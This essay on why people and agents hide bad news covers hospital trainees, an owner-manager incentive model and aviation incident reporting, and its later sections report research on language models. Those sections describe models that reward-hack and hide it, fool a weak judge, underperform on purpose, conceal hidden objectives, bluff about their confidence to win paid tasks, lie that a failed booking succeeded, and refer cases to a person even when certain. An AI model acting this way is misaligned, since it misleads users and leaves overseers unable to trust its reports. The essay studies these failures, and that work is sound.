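A trainee doctor may not call his senior because he wants a different treatment from the one the senior would choose, because he values making the decision himself, or because he is afraid of looking incompetent. His silence looks the same to an observer in each case. A hospital could find out which reason applies by changing what happens when he asks. For example, it could route some questions through a desk that removes the trainee's name, or have the senior promise to advise him and leave the decision to him.

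| Reason for silence | Senior decides, without knowing who asked | Senior only advises, but knows who asked | Senior decides, wants the same outcome and does not know who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a different outcome | Stays silent | Asks | Asks |
| Values control | Stays silent | Asks | Stays silent |
| Fears seeming incompetent | Asks | Stays silent | Asks |

The results would rarely be so clear, because one person can have all three motives. If Ferreira and colleagues are right about self-reliance, some trainees who value control might also want to manage without help, and so refuse even advice that left them free to decide. The trainee must also know what the senior doctor wants and believe her promise not to take over.

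The Canadian trainees may have taken their questions to nurses and peers either because nurses and peers had less power to overrule them or because they had less influence over their evaluations. Questions asked during a consultation offer a better test of these two explanations, because the patient may be listening. The survey *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training* covered barriers to asking in front of the patient, and it recommends training doctors to ask for help in ways that improve the patient's impression of their competence. If a trainee asks the same supervisor more readily when the patient cannot hear, a wish for control is unlikely to explain the difference, since the supervisor has the same power to overrule him in both cases.

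Each motive needs a different response. A trainee who is afraid of looking incompetent may speak up if his senior cannot use the question against him. That protection will not help much if he is silent because he wants to make the decision himself, but he may speak more freely if he can report a doubt and still decide. Letting him decide is risky when he wants a different outcome from the senior doctor, who can then set limits in advance, as the owner did with the manager's budget, and let him decide within them.

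## Reports that cannot be used against the reporter

A hospital can let a trainee put a question to a senior doctor anonymously, but a manager at a building firm can't anonymously warn the owner about his project, because she knows who runs it. She can promise not to hold an early warning against him. But she wants the warning so that she can cancel a bad project, and if she cancels it, he loses whatever he would have earned from its success.

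### The price of an early warning

In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) worked out what such a warning costs the principal, here the firm's owner. Suppose a job earns the firm £50,000 if it succeeds and loses it £50,000 if it fails. Early on, only the manager learns the chance of success. If he has been idle, that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If he has worked hard, at a cost to himself of £1,000, it is as if he drew two such chances and kept the better one, so the average chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The owner can't see how hard he works and can't pay him less than his basic wage, so she motivates him with bonuses.

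If she never cancels a job, hard work raises the chance of success by one sixth, and a £6,000 bonus for success is just enough to make it worthwhile. She can also get his honest estimate without paying extra, since it doesn't affect his pay. She might use it to line up other work in case this job fails. Levitt and Snyder show that the principal doesn't have to pay extra for information as long as she does nothing that obscures how the project would have turned out.

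Now suppose she wants to cancel every job with less than a 50% chance of success, because those jobs lose money on average. A manager who thinks a job has a 30% chance of success still expects £1,800 from his bonus if he says nothing, and would get nothing if the job were cancelled, so she has to pay him for bad news. For him to report exactly the jobs she wants to cancel, a warning must earn him half as much as a success. A failure without a warning earns him no bonus.

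This payment weakens his reason to work hard, because an idle manager has bad news to report half the time and a hard-working one only a quarter of the time. With £6,000 for success and £3,000 for a warning, hard work would bring him only £500 more, which is too little to make the effort worthwhile, so she has to double both bonuses. The cancellations save her about £4,200 per job, but the expected bonus rises by £4,500, so she would have been better off without the warnings.

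| Owner cancels if the chance of success is below | Bonus for success | Bonus for a warning | Average earnings from the job | Average bonus paid | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancels | £6,000 | none | £16,700 | £4,000 | £12,700 |
| 1/3 | £8,100 | £2,700 | £19,800 | £5,500 | £14,300 |
| 1/2 | £12,000 | £6,000 | £20,800 | £8,500 | £12,300 |

She does best by promising to cancel a job only when its chance of success is below about a third, even though this means letting some jobs run that lose money on average. A job with a 49% chance of success loses £1,000 on average, so cancelling it saves her little. But cancelling it also loses her evidence of how hard the manager worked, because nobody will know whether the job would have succeeded.

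The owner's promise is hard to keep. When the manager reports a 40% chance of success, the job will lose £10,000 on average, so she would like to cancel it. If she can't bind herself, he will believe only that she'll cancel any job with a less than even chance, and in this example she would rather give up on warnings altogether than follow that policy. Levitt and Snyder solve this by giving the manager the right to cancel. If he gets £8,100 for a success and £2,700 for a cancellation, he will stop a job when its chance of success falls below a third, because his expected bonus from continuing is then less than £2,700.

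They acknowledge that their evidence from real organisations is anecdotal. They point out that firms trust outside auditors partly because auditors did not produce the results and so have no reason to hide bad ones. But an auditor who later realises that he missed a fraud has a reason to hide it.

### Pilots who report to NASA

An aviation authority that hears about a near miss wants to know what went wrong so that other crews can avoid it. It seldom wants to cancel anything, so by Levitt and Snyder's reasoning this information should be easy to get. But pilots have a reason not to report, because the same authority punishes them for breaking rules.

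The United States dealt with this after a TWA airliner hit a hillside near Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to pay for a voluntary reporting system and to offer incentives for using it. NASA would run it as a neutral third party. The system, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system.

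A federal regulation and an FAA circular, both cited in NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter, protect people who report. The regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. Under the circular, even if the FAA learns of a pilot's violation in some other way, it waives the fine or suspension if he reported to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, and the FAA had not found him in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record that he broke the rule. NASA returns the part of the form with his name on it, which gives him proof that he filed.

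NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By 2025 the average was about 11,000, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025).

Pilots probably file some of these reports as insurance. Suppose a pilot strays from his assigned altitude and thinks there is a 1% chance that the FAA will pursue him. If a suspension would cost him $20,000, filing is worth $200 to him, and the form does not take long to fill in. His decision then depends on his chance of being caught and hardly at all on whether anyone could learn from the report. A fee like the one Takáts proposed for banks would discourage such filings, but it would also deter pilots who would file only to help others.

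Needless reports do less damage here than in Takáts's model because experts sort them before anyone acts on them, though they still take up time. InvestigateWest reported some years ago that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, but NASA fully processed only 20% of them. Full processing included contacting the reporter and publishing a summary. Linda Connell, the system's director at the time, said its funding had been flat since 1997.

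### Denmark before and after 2001

People who reported aviation incidents in Denmark lost their protection in 1997 and later regained it. The country's freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. Christensen, a director at the authority, adds that accident investigators stopped passing it supplementary information.

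Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the resulting system, in which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and airports must report incidents and can be fined if they don't. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom of information, and revealing a reporter's identity is an offence.

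The law also gives each witness a reason to report before someone else does. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is safe only if he has reported it too.

The new system came into force in August 2001. Over the next two years, reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% of them, or nearly 870, concerned air traffic control, and many of these described types of problem that nobody had reported before. The authority later received an average of about 3,700 reports a year.

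The 75% increase is less impressive if it starts from the low point of 1998. If the number of reports had halved and stayed at that level, a 75% rise would bring it back to only 88% of its 1996 level. The two figures may not cover the same reports, but much of the increase could be a recovery from the damage of 1997. The reports from air traffic control are stronger evidence that the law led to new kinds of reporting.

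They do not show that immunity was the cause, because the law made reporting compulsory and safe at the same time. The fall after 1997 is better evidence of this, since it followed a loss of confidentiality. Something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 an airliner taking off from Amsterdam had to brake because another aircraft was being towed across the runway, and prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon says that reporting fell by 50% afterwards. Dekker and Laursen describe a general pattern in which reports increase greatly when a system becomes confidential, and drop or stop when courts threaten to expose the people who file them.

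### More reports and more safety

None of these counts measures safety, since either a rise or a fall can be good news. ASRS now receives about 27 times as many reports a month as it did at first, while flying has become much safer. A rise can mean more incidents, more willingness to report them, easier forms or more people filing to protect themselves. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA welcomed the 2023 surge as a good sign. AIN reported that when reports fell in a separate American programme in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation listed safer flying among the possible reasons, but cautioned that staff might simply be taking part less.

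Following one hazard after somebody has acted on the reports is more informative. Danish reports drew attention to runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. The authority ran a campaign about them in autumn 2002 and traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have made pilots report more at first and make fewer mistakes later. The fall could also mean that private pilots lost interest in reporting, but this is less likely because the overall flow of reports held up.

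Immunity could also make people careless, just as paying for warnings made the manager idle. Pilots have some reason to stay careful anyway, because they are on board the aircraft they endanger. The exclusions from immunity also discourage carelessness. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by GAIN, an international group of aviation organisations, rejects a blanket amnesty on the grounds that employees would not find it credible and that it could conflict with natural justice. In its foreword, the psychologist James Reason estimates that organisations judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable, so most people could report safely even if recklessness were punished.

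A reporter who is protected from punishment can still face other consequences. A Danish air traffic controller whose report reveals that his skills have declined may have to retrain, or may lose his certification. These measures are not meant to penalise him, but that may not reassure a controller who fears for his job.

### Confessions from a language model

In December 2025, OpenAI applied a similar idea to a language model. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which gives each answer a score (the reward) and makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can learn to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. If admitting this lowers the score, training teaches the model to keep quiet about it, much as tests that penalise "I don't know" teach it to guess.

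OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which researchers tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a user's request and receives a reward for the answer in the usual way.
2. A further instruction asks it for a confession. It must list everything the answer should have achieved, assess whether the answer did so, and note any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
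3. A second model scores the confession for honesty and completeness alone.
4. That score affects only how the model learns to confess. It neither raises nor lowers the reward for the answer.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and still keep what it gained by cheating. This resembles the case in which Levitt and Snyder's owner never cancels a job. In both cases, the agent loses nothing by telling the truth, because the report changes nothing else.

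The model might still learn to deceive the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues think it usually won't, because honesty is easier. Suppose a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of succeeding by honest work and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. A false confession might also succeed half the time, but a model that cheated can point to the trick it used, which the judge can easily check. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it gets more reward on average than a false one.

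One experiment tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long. The judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly all its failures.

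Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. It would be about 9% if the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them.

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. In the bookkeeper's terms, these are failures to estimate p, which immunity can't fix. It is also unclear how much dishonesty the training removed. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The main change was that the model more often said plainly that it had broken an instruction, where before it might have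 said it was unsure. That could reflect greater honesty or just more careful checking. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test that gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason.

Confessing too much was apparently a smaller problem. When the model had behaved well, it mostly said so or did not raise the matter, both before and after training.

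OpenAI also stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and that the experiments used little computing power and data. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer its developers' questions honestly and still not mention a problem they didn't think to ask about. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, may reveal such problems, and in many of their comparisons it was the better guide to what had influenced an answer.

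### Later tests

A partial replication by a researcher writing as abhishuoza used a much smaller model and the same kind of word-counting task. Confessions again became more honest with training. They stayed honest when the instructions mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failures would count against the model. But when the instructions told the model to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it confessed honestly to only about 3% of its failures. Forcing untrained models to count each word before confessing removed most of their false confessions, which supports OpenAI's view that confusion is the main obstacle. The replication did not reproduce how the cheating arose, because the small model never discovered the trick itself and the prompt had to ask for word counts in brackets.

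Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual errors and then questioned them about hidden objectives. These models revealed almost all of the objectives, while a model without the training lied. But the training examples included deliberate lies that the model then admitted, and in a follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that training on these examples made the model get more facts wrong on similar questions. OpenAI's method avoids that risk because it does not change how the main answer is trained.

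The underlying problem remained in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*).

### Who can break the promise

In the building firm, the owner is tempted to break her promise every time she hears bad news. Giving the manager the right to cancel removes that temptation.

The FAA has less opportunity to break its promise to a pilot, because NASA receives the reports and does not pass on the pilot's name. In 1997 another law compelled the Danish authority to expose its reporters, so a promise from the authority would not have been enough and Denmark needed an act of parliament. A later parliament could still repeal that protection. If there is a breach, pilots and controllers can stop reporting, and the Danish figures suggest that they do so within about a year.

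A language model has no independent body to report to, as pilots have in NASA. The developer sets the reward, reads the confessions and decides what to do about them, and the model cannot check that its confessions are rewarded separately from its answers. During training it doesn't need to check, because its behaviour follows from the rewards it actually receives, whatever anyone has promised. But the developer could break the separation by accident. If it used confessions to find bad answers and then lowered the reward for the whole exchange, including the confession, training would start to teach the model to conceal its faults. A model that understood its own training might also foresee that admitting a fault would lead developers to train the fault away. If it wanted to keep behaving that way, a separate reward might not be enough to make it confess.

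After release, other people can also interfere with a model's reports. If larger models respond as the small one did in the replication, anyone who writes a model's instructions can get it to report that all is well by telling it to.

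## A language model paid for each task it is given

In OpenAI's experiments, a model's confession could not reduce the reward for its answer. An AI that states its confidence before starting work has more to lose, because the user may decide not to give it the task. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an AI in this position in *The Confidence Game*.

In the paper's example, a software engineer has a series of features to build. For each one, a coding agent tells her how confident it is that it can succeed, and she either gives the agent the feature or writes it herself. The agent earns a fee whenever she gives it one, whether or not its code works. If she writes the feature herself, she never finds out whether the agent would have succeeded.

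Arghal and colleagues use "over-reporting" to mean that the agent claims more confidence than it has. But such an agent hides a doubt from its principal, so in the terms used for the bookkeeper it is under-reporting. They also call this bluffing, which avoids the confusion.

### The rules of the game

The game has two rounds, with one task in each. A finished task is worth 1 to the engineer. Doing it herself always works but takes effort she values at 0.5, while the agent charges 0.1. The agent succeeds at easy tasks 85% of the time and at hard ones 15% of the time. These values come from Arghal and colleagues' experiment. The engineer gains by handing over a task only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%, so she wants to hand over only the easy tasks.

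The agent knows which kind of task it faces and reports either "high" or "low" confidence. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a weak one 20%. An honest agent always tells the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever will bring in the most fees. The engineer doesn't know whether her agent is honest or whether it is able, so she estimates how likely each is and revises her estimates after each report and result. In the first round, a strategic agent puts weight δ on the current fee and 1 − δ on the next one.

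### Why the engineer cannot expect the truth

Suppose the engineer thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or weak. Suppose she also believes its first report. She will be more careful in the second round, because a strategic agent with no later fees to protect will always report "high".

If the first task is hard, a strategic agent does much better by bluffing. When it says "high", she hands over the task and the agent earns the fee. The agent will probably fail, but she believes the task was easy, and 15% of easy tasks fail, so she attributes the failure to bad luck. The bluff also improves her opinion of the agent, because able agents find more tasks easy. She now thinks there is an 80% chance that it is able, and she will hand over the second task if it says "high" again.

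If the model admits that the first task is hard, it loses that fee. Her estimate of the chance that it is able also drops to 20%, so she will not act on a "high" in the second round, and the model loses the second fee too. It would earn both fees by bluffing.

The general proof follows the same lines. Let c be the fee, and let V(low) and V(high) be what the agent can expect from the second round after each report, weighted by 1 − δ. It will admit that a task is hard only if this improves its prospects by at least as much as the fee it gives up:

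V(low) − V(high) ≥ δc.

But if the engineer believes every report, an admission lowers her opinion of the agent's ability and leaves her opinion of its honesty unchanged. It cannot improve the agent's prospects, so

V(low) − V(high) ≤ 0 < δc.

Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, because the engineer's trust would itself give a strategic agent a reason to bluff. (The proof sets aside cases where she refuses all help in the second round although both sides would gain if she accepted it.)

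### How much a strategic agent bluffs

Once the engineer expects bluffs, a failure can damage the agent's reputation. How much this matters depends on how far she trusted the agent at first.

Suppose strategic agents bluff on every hard task, and the user starts out 90% sure that her agent is honest. If it says "high" and fails, her confidence in its honesty falls to 57%. That is still enough for her to act on its next "high", so a strategic agent loses nothing by bluffing. Her high initial trust gives it no reason to tell the truth, and it will bluff on every hard task however much it cares about the future.

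If she starts out only 50% sure, a failure brings her down to 13%, and the agent loses the second fee. A "low", on the other hand, would prove its honesty, since strategic agents never say it, and so would secure that fee. A bluff earns the current fee for certain but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. It therefore pays when

δ/(1 − δ) > 0.85,

which means when δ is above 0.46. This is the bookkeeper's formula with E set to zero. The current fee is V, the value of keeping the task, and the next fee is S, the penalty if an error comes to light. When the engineer believed every report, a failure brought no penalty, so S was zero and the agent had no reason ever to admit a doubt.

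An agent that cares more about the future still bluffs on some hard tasks. If it never bluffed, the engineer would have no reason to suspect a bluff after a failure, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing. If it always bluffed on hard tasks, a "low" would prove its honesty, and the agent would do better to report "low" than to bluff. In this example it bluffs on 65% of hard tasks. At that rate, a "low" is just strong enough evidence of honesty to leave the engineer indifferent about trusting the agent next time. Making the agent even more patient doesn't change this rate, but it does change how often she gives it the second task after a "low".

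Also, in a narrow range of beliefs, she would stop trusting the agent after a bluff even if the task succeeded. In that range, the agent bluffs on every hard task if it values the current fee more than the next one.

### When an agent would hide its ability

An agent could also report "low" for an easy task, which Arghal and colleagues call under-reporting. In the bookkeeper's terms it is over-reporting, because the agent reports a doubt it doesn't have. The engineer then does the task herself, so she cannot see the agent fail, but the agent normally earns no fee.

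Hiding ability can pay only if she thinks a "low" is at least as good a sign as a "high". Let h be the chance that the agent is honest. Let s(easy) and s(hard) be how often a strategic agent says "high" about each kind of task. Honest agents say "high" about every easy task and no hard ones, so she hears "high" about an easy task with probability h + (1 − h)s(easy), and about a hard one with probability (1 − h)s(hard). A "high" stops being good news only if the second figure is at least as large as the first, that is, if

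s(hard) − s(easy) ≥ h/(1 − h).

The left side cannot exceed 1, and the right side reaches 1 when h is one half. Arghal and colleagues prove that in equilibrium an agent hides its ability only if the user thinks the chance that it is honest is below one half. For this to happen, strategic agents have to reverse the usual meanings of the words, and there have to be enough of them to outweigh the honest agents who use the words normally. Changing the fee does not alter this limit.

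### Earlier work on advisers with a reputation

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) showed that an adviser whose motives are uncertain gains by building trust with accurate information, and sometimes by exploiting that trust later. The strategic agent does this when it admits that its first task is hard and then bluffs in the second round.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) explains that even an adviser who shares the principal's aims may lie to protect a reputation. Suppose the owner of the building firm suspects that her bookkeeper takes bribes from the timber supplier. He is honest, and he thinks the supplier's latest invoice is fine. But a bribed bookkeeper would also tell her to pay it, so he may query the invoice to avoid looking bribed. He may do this even if he cares only about the firm, because he wants her to listen to his advice in future. In Morris's model, if this concern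 is strong enough, the adviser's messages convey no information.

Arghal and colleagues assume that honest agents in the Confidence Game always report truthfully. If these agents could choose their reports too, some might say "low" about an easy task to show that they were not bluffing, which would make "low" unreliable as well.

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) consider an expert who wants to look well informed. In their simplest case, the expert's evidence is either favourable or unfavourable. Suppose it is right 70% of the time, and everyone already thinks that a project has an 80% chance of success. If his evidence points to failure, success is still 63% likely, so he predicts success because he wants to be right. The principal never learns that his evidence was unfavourable. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when the evidence can take a finer range of values,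 full honesty is almost never an equilibrium, even though the expert doesn't care what the principal decides. In cheap talk with a fixed bias, by contrast, the adviser wants a particular decision.

The agent in the Confidence Game has a reputation for both honesty and ability, and the user sees its results only if she gives it the task. It also earns a fee for each task it is given. Arghal and colleagues cite a model by Camara and Dupuis in which the expert is rewarded only through his reputation and advises against action too often, because nobody learns whether that advice was wrong. The fee has a large effect on the direction of the agent's lies, because it gives the agent a reason to encourage the user to assign it the task.

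### What a language model did

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, as the agent. They combined 25 pairs of beliefs about its honesty and ability with four values of δ to make 100 situations. The model faced each situation 20 times with an easy task and 20 times with a hard one. The prompt stated p, its exact chance of success, so the model could not misjudge it. Before reporting, the model had to write down the payoff it expected in each round from each possible report. A formula determined the user's decisions.

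The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, even though it had information showing only a 15% chance of success. It did so on 98% of the easy tasks, so it almost never hid its ability. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations, and at most 90% of the time in any of them.

| User's trust at the start | Share of hard tasks with a bluff | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
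|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive a failure | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| | Theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Would not survive a failure | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| | Theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Too low to delegate if all strategic agents bluff | Model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |
| | Theory | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |

The close match in the middle rows is partly luck. The theoretical 57% is an average over nine pairs of beliefs, with predicted rates from 14% to 93%, while the model's rate hardly varied. The model bluffed more once δ passed the threshold of 0.46, as the theory predicts when trust is fragile. But the increase was just as large when trust would have survived a failure, although the theory predicts no increase in that case.

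Arghal and colleagues think the model bluffed less than the theory predicts because it was too pessimistic about the user. In situations where the user was certain to act on a "high" report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When its reputation was safe whatever happened, it estimated the next round's value at less than half the fee it was sure to receive. Excluding the nearly one third of cases where its figures gave no reason to choose one report over the other, its reports were consistent with its figures 95% of the time. But it gave the figures and the report in the same response, so the figures may partly rationalise a choice it was inclined to make anyway. The apparent pessimism could therefore reflect some reluctance to lie.

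The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. With four other versions, the model bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks, so the headline figure of 56% is the lowest of the five. Arghal and colleagues discarded the results of a sixth version, which didn't say what the user wanted. The model often treated dishonesty as saying the opposite of the truth, and so denied being confident about easy tasks. Its answers seem to reflect role-play as well as an attempt to earn the fee.

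### Real mathematics questions

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once when simply asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and once as the first round of the game. The experiment used 478 questions and produced 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
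| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right, minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher confidence, and the rest came from worse answers. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why the answers got worse, and neither shortening the prompt nor allowing longer answers prevented the decline. The doubling is therefore weaker evidence of bluffing than it first appears.

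The last row of the table is better evidence, because it shows how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the model reported a confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it. Its reports were also cruder in the game, where 56% were exactly 1 and 94% were round tenths, compared with 10% round tenths when it answered plainly.

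On questions where the model had been less than 60% confident outside the game, it claimed at least 60% confidence in the game about two thirds of the time. Some of that may be chance, since a question that got an unusually low figure the first time would tend to get a higher one the second time anyway.

### What bluffing costs the user

On average, the engineer gains 0.25 by handing over an easy task instead of doing it herself, and loses 0.45 by handing over a hard one. Each bluff she believes therefore cancels the gain from handing over almost two easy tasks.

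Suppose half of all agents are honest, half are able, and the user believes every report. If every report were honest, she would gain 0.125 per task. She loses half of that gain if strategic agents bluff on 56% of their hard tasks, and 90% if they bluff on all of them. Arghal and colleagues did the full calculation for their 100 situations and found that a trusting user lost 68% of the possible gains over the two rounds.

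A wary user who knew exactly how often strategic agents bluffed could recover only 29% of this loss, because she could not tell which "high" reports were bluffs. In the example with the 56% rate, tasks with a "high" report still succeed about 70% of the time. That is above her threshold of 60%, so she does best to accept them all, as a trusting user would.

The 68% rests partly on assumptions. The experiment covered only the first round. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. It also uses the same bluffing rate for weak agents, although the model bluffed about 11 percentage points less often when Arghal and colleagues told it that it was weak.

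More capable agents do less harm because they find fewer tasks hard and so have less to bluff about. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user is better off without them unless at least 64% are able. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the possible gains.

Wariness can also backfire. If more than 73% of these strategic agents are able, a user who knows how often they bluff but underestimates their ability does worse than one who believes them, because she turns down help she should accept. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found a similar problem with real people. Telling them how well calibrated an AI was helped them notice when its confidence was wrong, but they then relied on it too little, and their decisions were no better.

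### Does a language model have anything to gain?

The experiment's fee of 0.1 was only a number in a prompt, and the model could not spend it. The prompt also told the model to maximise its total payoff, described it as "STRATEGIC", and explained that such an agent's report need not match the truth. The other versions of the prompt explained the game differently or asked the model to write down different things, but they gave it the same role. The experiment therefore shows how a model acts when someone gives it an incentive to bluff, but it does not show that models in ordinary use have such an incentive.

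Arghal and colleagues reply that training on human feedback can create such an incentive without anyone intending it. This can happen even if the model doesn't want approval, just as a model can learn to guess from tests that give no credit for "I don't know" without wanting high marks.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, examined people's choices between pairs of answers and found that, other things being equal, they tended to prefer the answer that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model on these choices therefore gives it some reward for agreeing with users instead of correcting them.

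The second study is closer to the engineer's problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, where only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, it learned to recognise those users and give them such advice, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests often failed to detect these changes.

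These users were language models, and the researchers had designed their feedback to be easy to exploit. The lie about the booking also worked because users gave their approval before they could find out that they had no ticket. If people rated an AI only after seeing how its work turned out, they would penalise many of its bluffs. The agent in the Confidence Game, however, keeps its fee when it fails.

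Real feedback also seems less one-sided. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human choices between answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more agreeable on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Training on such data might encourage a model to hide doubts on some subjects but not others.

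El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, offer further evidence that training can give models an incentive to mislead even when their instructions oppose it. They trained models to win sales, votes or attention from simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and the models misled audiences even when instructed to be truthful. This answers part of the objection to the Confidence Game, where the instructions invited the model to bluff. But El and Zou measured false claims to an audience, and Williams and colleagues measured lies about work that had already failed. Neither study tested whether training makes a model overstate its chances to get a task.

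A company could also supply the incentive directly. Companies that build products on a language model write its instructions, and users may never see them. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could write hidden instructions that make a model's reports less informative. A prompt like the one in the experiment would make commercial sense for a company that charges by the task. The model given that prompt bluffed on more than half of its hard tasks. To find out when a model admits doubt without such a prompt, researchers need experiments that offer it no fee.

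## Language models and coding assistants deciding whether to act or ask

In an experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, each model chose only whether to act on its own prediction or pass the case to a person. It received no fee for either choice.

They tested eight models, two each from OpenAI (GPT-5), Alibaba (Qwen), Meta (Llama) and Mistral. The cases came from records of real decisions: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether reviewers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone rated higher.

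Each conversation had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint from a simple statistical rule, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, and then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction again and chose to implement it or escalate. The hint gave the model a rough estimate of how likely its prediction was to be right, so a model that escalated more than another was not necessarily less sure of its predictions.

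All eight models escalated less when the hint was more accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the hint accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below uses that threshold to show how many times as bad as a question an error would have to be for the threshold to be the best one for the model's principal.

| Model | Accuracy at which it switches to acting | Chance of error above which it refers | Error cost ÷ question cost that would justify this |
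|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 47% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 44% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 19% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 15% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 9% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 8% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | refers even when certain | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | refers even when certain | none |

Nobody had told the models what errors or questions cost, so most of these thresholds would be reasonable for some kind of firm. GPT-5-mini's would suit a firm whose errors cost only twice as much as a question. It would not suit the building firm, where an error costs twenty times as much as a question, because the model would usually pay an invoice that had a 45% chance of being wrong. The thresholds of the two models at the bottom would not suit any firm, although "over 100%" comes from extending a straight line through results that sometimes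 rose and fell.

The threshold did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger GPT-5 model acted far more readily than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model was more cautious than its smaller counterpart. The type of question also affected the results. When six of the models had to predict whom a driver would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable crash, they escalated 68% to 98% of the time, and the hint made little difference for most of them.

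### What the models assumed about their own accuracy

The researchers then removed the hint. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without a hint and when told it is 90% accurate, it presumably estimates its own accuracy at about 90%. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

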